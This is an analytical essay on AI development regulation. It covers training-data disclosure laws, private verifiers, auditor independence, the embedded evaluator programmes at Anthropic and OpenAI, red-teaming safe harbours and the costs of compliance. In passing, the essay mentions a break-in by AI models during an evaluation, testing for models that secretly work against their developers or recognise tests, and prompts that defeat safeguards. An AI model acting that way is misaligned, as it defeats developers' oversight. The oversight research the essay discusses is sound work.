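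Rights holders complain that the existing summaries are too general. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* describes the EU template as offering "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail" and doubts its practical value for licensing. Another Californian bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. In June 2026 Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* that this is practically impossible because the information often doesn't exist. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a blog post or takes a photograph, and no register lists every owner. But developers do know which websites they copied, so the European list of domains is a workable compromise.

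New Mexico's HB 60, the bill that requires disclosure of the factors in the data behind an output, has a different flaw. Wang and colleagues object that it covers systems that generate content but requires disclosures designed for task-specific systems. The bill also requires disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets", which for a general-purpose model may include millions of websites.

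AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, so part of this criticism applies to California. But asking for sources is less bad than asking for the factors behind a paragraph of text. Developers can identify sources at the level of websites and large datasets, whereas they could not identify those factors however hard they tried.

Confidential disclosure would address several of these objections. The AI Act already requires developers to keep more detailed documentation for the AI Office than they publish. A regulator could examine the exact data mix and filters without showing them to rivals. Researchers could use the developer's machines to search the data for test questions and take away only the results. An illustrator could submit a drawing and learn whether a copy was in the training data, though the search might miss an edited version.

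The disadvantage of confidential disclosure is that the public has to trust whoever reviews the documents. A regulator with few technical staff might file them without reading them, and outside researchers wouldn't know. Rights holders also gain nothing from documents that only officials can see. Confidential disclosure suits the data mix and the filters, but developers can publish the list of domains, the collection dates and the overlap with tests without revealing much.

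### Supporters who reject other development rules

Governor Newsom approved AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month in which he vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who endorse few specific duties for developers, also accept some form of meaningful transparency, although they don't single out training data. Bommasani and colleagues list data acquisition among the areas where the public lacks information. (Bommasani and Wan worked on both that report and the index, so the two are not independent of each other.)

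Like SB 53's disclosure duties, a requirement that developers publicly summarise their training data can be justified without predicting a catastrophe. It would also help people who favour regulating how AI is used, because it would give hospitals and employers information about the AI products they are responsible for.

However, a company can favour strict safety rules and still resist rules on training data, because the latter affect its rivals and its copyright bills. Musk cautiously backed SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. xAI is now fighting AB 2013, which is much milder than SB 1047 by most measures.

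## Who should test the models: government, private verifiers and independent researchers

Confidential documents help only if a competent outsider reads them, and a developer's own safety tests need the same outside review. Government testers, private verifiers and independent researchers could all provide that review, though on very different terms.

| | Who chooses them | What they can see | How freely they can publish |
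|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The state | What the law or the developer allows | Often not at all, when findings concern weapons or trade secrets |
| Private verifiers | The developer, a regulator or both | What a contract or a licence provides | Usually after the developer or the regulator has reviewed the text |
| Independent researchers | Nobody, since they pick their own questions | Mostly what any customer can see | Freely, though the developer may close their accounts |

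Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether a model's advice would work, and they don't depend on developers for income. But CAISI can test only the models that developers give it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Several other proposals leave much of the testing to private bodies.

### A market for private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants governments to create "regulatory markets" for AI, an idea she set out with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences. *Legal Infrastructure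 for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that such markets would draw private money and invention into regulating AI.

The idea suits some risks better than others. A government could limit the gap in how hiring tools rank equally qualified men and women, because anyone with the rankings can measure it. It can't measure success in preventing catastrophic attacks by counting them, because a year without one is weak evidence of success. For those risks, the government would have to prescribe tests or practices, which leaves private regulators less room to devise their own.

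Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary version in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could try different standards, and a developer that disliked all of them could go uncertified and remain open to these claims. Ball preferred this to a central regulator, which he expected to adapt too slowly.

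If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, if he were identified, but couldn't recover its losses from the developer in tort. This protection might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer had misused the models. It also wouldn't help a company accused of discrimination, because Ball's proposal doesn't change civil rights or consumer protection law.

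ARI rejects this bargain. Under its blueprint, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity, or even a presumption in its favour. The two positions differ partly because Ball's scheme is voluntary and needs a reward to attract companies, whereas ARI's is compulsory. A legislature without the votes to make testing compulsory might still consider Ball's scheme, but the burden would fall on the people harmed by misuse, who have no say in which body certifies the developer.

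ARI also doubts that a healthy market in verification exists yet, so it would introduce private verifiers in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. For each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the developer also chooses an accredited verifier, which examines it alongside the government.
3. Two verifiers examine each kind of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

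A kind of risk would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that there were enough qualified verifiers for it. The government would still do some of the examinations in every phase, so that it could repeat a verifier's work. ARI allows for private help because it expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of competence.

Under ARI's division of roles, verifiers would check only whether a developer follows its safety framework, and the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier decide that for the largest developers. ARI's division seems better, because how much risk the public should accept is a political question, and voters can't remove a verifier.

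### When the developer picks and pays the examiner

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Under Illinois's audit law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in most industries do. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with pollution auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists randomly chose about half of 473 such plants for a new system that lasted two years. Under this system, they assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians remeasured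 some of the same pollution, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, even though the true levels were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then polluted less, presumably because it had become harder to buy a favorable report.

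The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors and how much from repeating the measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive its developer. Even so, the findings give legislators a good reason not to copy the old arrangement. They also suggest that a second examiner should be able to repeat the first one's work, which for AI requires the same access.

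ARI borrows several of these remedies. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and rules would restrict job moves between examiners and the companies they examine. A cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. The United States has only five to ten frontier companies, so that cap can't be very low. A verifier with three equal clients and no other business gets a third of its income from each.

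Arrangements for outside testing now vary. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. In it, Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

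Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they test. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. In an undated post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied ever having claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

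A developer could let somebody else choose the reviewer. According to the newsletter Signal and Syntax, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes the reviewers somewhat more independent of the company's managers, though the trust is still part of the company's governance.

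### What each level of access lets a researcher find

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. Auditors can have different levels of access, and each level supports different conclusions.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What she can find |
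|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The product that any customer uses | Biased rankings, invented facts, prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Privileged queries | Versions without filters, and the model's full written reasoning | Abilities that the filters hide, and signs that the model recognises a test |
| Weights, or the ability to retrain | The model itself, or tools to modify it on the developer's machines | What a thief could make it do, and internal activity behind an answer |
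| Internal records and staff | Training data, logs, unpublished tests, interviews | Whether the company keeps its promises and how it handles accidents |

Researchers can do a lot of useful testing with ordinary queries. For example, they can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and count how often the ranking changes. But with queries alone they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, and the developer may update the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

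Without retraining a model, researchers can learn little about what it would do if it were stolen. O'Brien and colleagues had to keep training their models to show that filtering biological texts out of the training data made dangerous knowledge hard to restore. Anyone can run this kind of test on a model with published weights, but for a closed model researchers need the developer's permission.

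Someone who downloads a model's published weights still can't see what the developer's own tests found or how its staff reacted. In the Hugging Face case, testing the model could not have uncovered one of the most important facts, which was that on-call employees saw a warning and let the evaluation continue.

Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. The tests also do not check company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo wants to sell or supply the embedded evaluators it recommends, but its description of the break-in agrees with what OpenAI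 has disclosed.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Developers had already allowed something similar on a smaller scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but could redact non-public information and withdraw from the exercise.

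Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

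Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports these terms, along with Anthropic's comparison of the METR team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. But as Gyges points out, a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

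The first large result came on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports their main estimate, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

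Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader power than the one it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could have helped other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything about its research.

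The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version of the same report. In that version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

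An earlier review had influenced the report itself. METR (2026) examined the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone. It expected the company to revise the public text. So an evaluator without formal powers can still get a developer to correct its account, at least when the developer wants the evaluator's endorsement.

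OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four organisations. The tasks below come from that announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the assessors' own statements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
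| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, unpaid, no published results on internal-only models |

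According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publicly list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It also states that its access isn't "employee-like".

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype, and the ban would prevent Transluce from telling the public what it found in a similar model. The full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it but has no duty to tell anyone outside OpenAI or its foundation.

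Apollo faces a different restriction, which bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers can at least learn that information is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain limits on what it can publish as an essential part of the agreement.

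Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them. Both companies chose to do this and have already allowed more access than any American law requires. But a voluntary arrangement is likely to be weakest at the company that most needs examining, because that company can decline.

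### Researchers nobody has invited

Most people who study AI models work at universities, newsrooms and small non-profits, and no developer has chosen them. They also have the least protection. Testing whether a model's safeguards work requires trying to get around them, which developers' terms of service usually forbid. A researcher who tries risks losing her account and, in principle, being sued.

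In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal promise is not to sue them, and the technical one is not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. A university or another independent body could decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

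Many companies had long made such promises to people who look for ordinary security holes, but the promises often did not cover research on bias or harmful advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this research, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control of their services.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens after someone finds a flaw in a model. It notes that a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others, yet researchers had no standard way to tell everyone affected. The paper recommends a common form for flaw reports, reporting programmes that cover more than security, and a central office to pass each report to every developer and deployer concerned. Such an office would also help with faults that medical,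 banking and employment regulators now see as isolated complaints.

Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for prompts that could reliably defeat their safeguards on biological weapons, but they chose the participants and required confidentiality. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard promise that companies can use to protect good-faith AI research.

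The EU's Code of Practice contains the broadest commitment. Companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models with systemic risk, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they behave responsibly. Companies still assess evaluators' applications for access, but the commitment comes close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for.

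### Article 40 and the right to study platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives researchers an enforceable right of access to social media companies. It applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a video app recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. She applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also publish her findings free of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator orders the platform to hand over the data. If the platform objects that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator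 decides. A separate rule lets researchers collect public data without an order.

The right has been slow to take effect. The first large platforms had to comply with the Act from August 2023, but the procedure for requesting non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025. Most of the record therefore concerns public data, and much of it involves platforms obstructing researchers. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for hindering researchers' access, using misleading account badges and keeping a poor advertising archive.

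Article 40 does not cover general-purpose models as such. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service, and even then researchers' right of access concerns the service's risks and wouldn't ordinarily extend to the model's weights. The AI Act gives powers of access to the AI Office and the experts it appoints, but gives outside researchers no equivalent powers. The useful part of Article 40 for AI is its procedure, in which a public authority picks the researchers and rules on the company's objections.

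### Which access could become a legal right

Developers object that each additional person with access increases the risk of theft, and this risk is real. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A small non-profit that held copies of several companies' weights would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The obvious precaution is to keep the model with its developer and have researchers work there, as OpenAI does by providing devices and a workspace on its premises for Transluce's staff.

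Commercial secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they read. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a careless evaluator could reveal to one company how the other trains its models. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before an evaluator joins a competitor reduce this risk. The need to protect secrets doesn't justify letting the company decide alone which findings the public may see.

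Misuse is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. A promise not to punish people for testing a public product gives criminals no new tool, since they can already use the product. Publishing a working method for defeating its safeguards might help them, so researchers should first give the developer time to fix the flaw. The objection is stronger for access to a model without filters, which nobody should get merely by claiming to do research.

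These differences suggest separate rights. Anyone should be able to test a released product in good faith, report flaws and publish the results without losing an account or facing a lawsuit. This would place little burden on developers, and many have accepted most of it in Europe. Vetted researchers, chosen by a regulator as under Article 40, could have a right to make privileged queries and to retrain models under supervision on the developer's machines. A legislature might apply that right only to the largest developers' models, because hosting visitors securely takes staff and computing power.

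Unreleased models, internal records and interviews with employees are too sensitive for a general right of access. Government examiners and accredited verifiers could have such a right, backed by penalties, which would then apply to the companies that now decline to take part. A less intrusive starting point is the register Hadfield proposes, in which developers would tell the government confidentially how large their frontier models are, what data and tests they used, and what risks they know of. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply.

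The law would also have to specify who decides what to redact. If a regulator could read the full report and overrule the developer, as Article 40 allows for trade-secret objections, METR's readers would know that someone other than Anthropic had judged the redacted evidence too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

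## Whether development rules slow useful progress

Reports, audits and approvals cost developers money, and if they delay a model, the people who would have used it have to wait. Opponents of development rules say these burdens are large and supporters say they are negligible, but the two sides often have different rules in mind. Having to publish a report slows a developer much less than having to wait for permission.

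### How each kind of rule slows a developer

A rule can slow progress in five ways. Paperwork takes up staff time. A release may have to wait while somebody finishes a test or reads an application. A developer may drop a line of research because it expects a regulator to block the result. Founders may decide not to start a company. Developers may publish less, by keeping their weights private or describing their methods more vaguely.

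| Effect | Disclosure | Audit | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Some | More, plus the auditor's fee | Most, because the developer has to prove its case |
| Delayed release | Little | Only if the audit has to finish first | Always, unless approval is immediate |
| Research not attempted | Little | Little | Likely where developers expect a refusal |
| Fewer new firms | Depends on exemptions for small firms | Depends on exemptions for small firms | Likely, because investors also face the risk of refusal |
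| Less open publication | Developers may word voluntary statements more cautiously | Similar to disclosure | Developers may stop releasing weights, which nobody can recall |

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Illinois will require a yearly audit, which shouldn't delay a release because the audit isn't tied to one. The MONITOR Act in Congress would require approval before release, so it could slow developers in all five ways. California's SB 27 would limit frontier research directly.

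### Apps, French firms and American medicines

The best measurements of these effects come from other industries. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Around that time, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so the missing apps probably included some that would have succeeded. Using a model of demand, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of their surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

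Janßen and colleagues compared apps before and after the law took effect, and they acknowledge that they had no unaffected comparison group. In the following year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law had effects worldwide or something else was removing apps. Google was clearing out old and low-quality apps during this period, and Apple's store lost a much smaller share of its apps.

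The fall in new apps is more convincing because it happened in both companies' stores. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had developed an app but decided not to launch it.

The GDPR applied to one-person developers as well as to large companies. Its closest counterpart among AI laws is California's AB 2013, which requires even startups to publish summaries of their training data. The app study provides a good reason to exempt small firms from such duties, but it offers little evidence about SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

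*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, compares French firms just below a regulatory threshold with other firms. Firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. If these duties discourage growth, firms just below 50 employees should innovate less, because a successful invention could push them over that threshold. The economists found that a smaller share of these firms innovated, and that when demand in their export markets grew, they responded with much less innovation than other firms did.

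Aghion and colleagues estimated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only minor inventions declined, apparently because firms that were going to cross the threshold anyway preferred to do so with a major invention.

These are labour rules, and the thresholds for AI developers are far higher. A developer with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid SB 53's heavier duties. It could more easily keep a training run just below 10²⁶ operations, so any effect like the French one would probably appear first at the compute thresholds.

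Drug approval is the closest parallel to licensing. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for decisions. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

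To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to 15 earlier years of data on new drugs, prescriptions and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year. As a rough check, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs, even after counting what they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. But he left out the law's effects on safety, so his figure doesn't show whether the law was worth having.

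Congress later sped up the process. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the FDA, which in return agreed to deadlines, such as reviewing 90% of priority applications within six months. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its extreme upper bound for the harm, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, is about 56,000 life-years. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) puts the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. (Philipson had been an adviser to the FDA's commissioner.) *Peltzman Revisited* finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

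An AI licensing office would therefore need deadlines for its decisions and enough money to meet them. The estimates of harm from faster drug review are harder to apply to AI. A bad drug usually injures patients one at a time, and the FDA can withdraw it. A developer can withdraw an AI model too, but not after publishing its weights. Economists could also count the drugs that companies withdrew, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many a faster review would let through.

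### What compliance costs an AI developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft rules would cost the developer of a general-purpose model.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
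| 10²⁶ operations | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The estimate covers San Francisco salaries for five extra employees to evaluate the model for at least three months. It also includes an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, based the estimate on Parliament's draft because it was the most burdensome version under negotiation.

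The percentages look especially small because the investment includes buying the chips. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the computing power for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million, and €1.4 million is about 2% of that. The final Act also differs from the draft. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's Code of Practice gives no estimate and says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

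The calculation also omits the cost of waiting, which is more important. It assumes that evaluation takes three months for the smallest of these models and more than five for the largest. If the evaluators can do most of this work while the developer is still training and improving the model, the evaluation costs little more than their salaries. But if the developer can't release the model until they finish, the lost months could cost far more than the whole compliance budget.

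American estimates of paperwork are also low. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that developers of the most powerful models report regularly to the US government. The bureau expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time.

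Business groups called the figure far too low, and they may be right. Rinehart notes that agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement for such estimates, and that federal auditors found one that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the bureau's figure was ten times too low, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work.

*SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier draft of the bill, argues that the added cost of SB 53 should be minimal for a company that already complies with similar bills proposed in New York and Michigan. That is plausible for New York's bill, which has since become law with much the same duties as SB 53. If a company that had just reached SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold employed ten compliance staff at $400,000 each, they would cost 0.8% of its revenue.

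Paperwork is therefore unlikely to slow a frontier developer much. Perault objects that large companies can absorb such costs more easily than startups, an objection that is stronger where a law doesn't exempt small firms.

### Late releases in Europe, and the pace since SB 53

Companies have released some AI products late in Europe, but the reasons they give are often unrelated to rules on AI development. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring Siri AI, its new assistant, to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being. It said EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest digital platforms (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Customers in China would also have to wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), which the EU's competition law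 can't explain.

Privacy law may also cause delays. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports research attributing the slower arrival of language models in Europe to data protection rules.

These cases support the general claim that regulation can delay AI, since Europeans go without a product whichever law is responsible. But they are weak evidence about the AI Act's rules for models, because Apple's dispute over the Digital Markets Act would remain even if the EU repealed those rules. A company that blames a law for a delay may also want the law changed, and regulators may describe the same negotiations differently.

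Developers sometimes hold models back without an approval rule. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model before the EU's AI Office could fine anyone. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU*, a lawyers' commentary, suggests that other developers may soon have to delay public access similarly until they have properly evaluated their models, which would make AI development less open. A rule that requires developers to wait delays a release only by the time it adds beyond what the developer would have waited anyway.

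Frontier development in the United States has not obviously slowed since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released new leading models since then, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests faster progress.

This doesn't show that SB 53 had no effect, or that it helped. Developers also had more computing power and better AI tools in 2026, and they might have moved even faster without the law. Researchers can't easily compare them with developers it doesn't cover, because the leading American companies all do business in California. The economists who studied the GDPR had the same difficulty. But SB 53 doesn't make anyone wait for approval, so there was little reason to expect a visible slowdown.

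### When a month's delay is worth it

A simple calculation can show how much safety a delay has to buy. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a new model would be worth $50 billion a year to its users and developer together, and a rule delays its release by one month. The delay costs:

$50 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $4.2 billion

Suppose the danger is a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than:

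$4.2 billion ÷ $1 trillion ≈ 0.42 percentage points

If the chance of such a disaster starts at 1%, it has to fall below 0.58%. Testing that prevented half of these disasters would be enough, because it would lower the chance to 0.5%, but testing that prevented a third would lower it only to about 0.67%.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row of the table changes the original example in one way.

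| Change | Cost of the rule | Required fall in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | 0.42 percentage points |
| The delay lasts three months | $12.5 billion | 1.25 points |
| Users get 80% of the value from an older model while they wait | $0.83 billion | 0.083 points |
| The disaster would cost $10 trillion | $4.2 billion | 0.042 points |
| The disaster would cost $1 billion | $4.2 billion | No reduction is large enough |
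| The rule requires a $5 million report and no delay | $5 million | 0.0005 points |

Under SB 53, a disaster that causes only property damage must cost about $1 billion to count as catastrophic. Delaying this model by a month would cost four times as much, so a legislature could justify the delay only by a much greater danger or the loss of many lives. The report is easier to justify, because it would be worth its cost if it had a one in 200,000 chance of preventing the trillion-dollar disaster.

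The example also assumes that the regulator delays only the dangerous model. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, a licensing office might have to consider about 15 models a year. If each were worth $50 billion a year and waited a month, the delays would cost $62.5 billion. To justify that cost, the office would have to cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 6.25 percentage points. If it could clear the 14 harmless models immediately, the required cut would fall back to 0.42 points, so a quick first check could matter more than a slightly better final test.

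The biggest weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the chance of disaster, or how much a month of testing would reduce it. Experts disagree by far more than the differences between the rows. The calculation also omits several other considerations:

- Money is a poor measure of lives, both those that a disaster would take and those that an earlier medical discovery would save.
- The developer and its customers would gain from an early release, while strangers might suffer most of the damage.
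- Society can't recover from some disasters, so it may reasonably pay more to avoid them than the average loss suggests.
- Others could use the month to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could exploit.
- If the delay also holds up every later model, the cost recurs.

Customers who can't get the delayed model may also use a less safe one from a developer outside the law's reach. *Peltzman Revisited* similarly argues that an analysis of drug regulation is incomplete if it ignores the potentially unsafe substitutes people turn to. If customers switch to a less safe model, the delay could cost $4.2 billion and leave the danger unchanged.

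### Adoption, trust and the laws that follow accidents

Some supporters of development rules reply that rules on uses slow progress more. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this without measuring it, but the official estimates that Rinehart collected are consistent with their claim. California's new privacy rules require many businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data and to let people opt out of automated decisions. The state's economists expected the risk assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and the rules on automated decisions $835 million. At $100 an hour, the federal reporting rule for developers would have cost about $500,000 a year, roughly one two-thousandth of those two costs combined.

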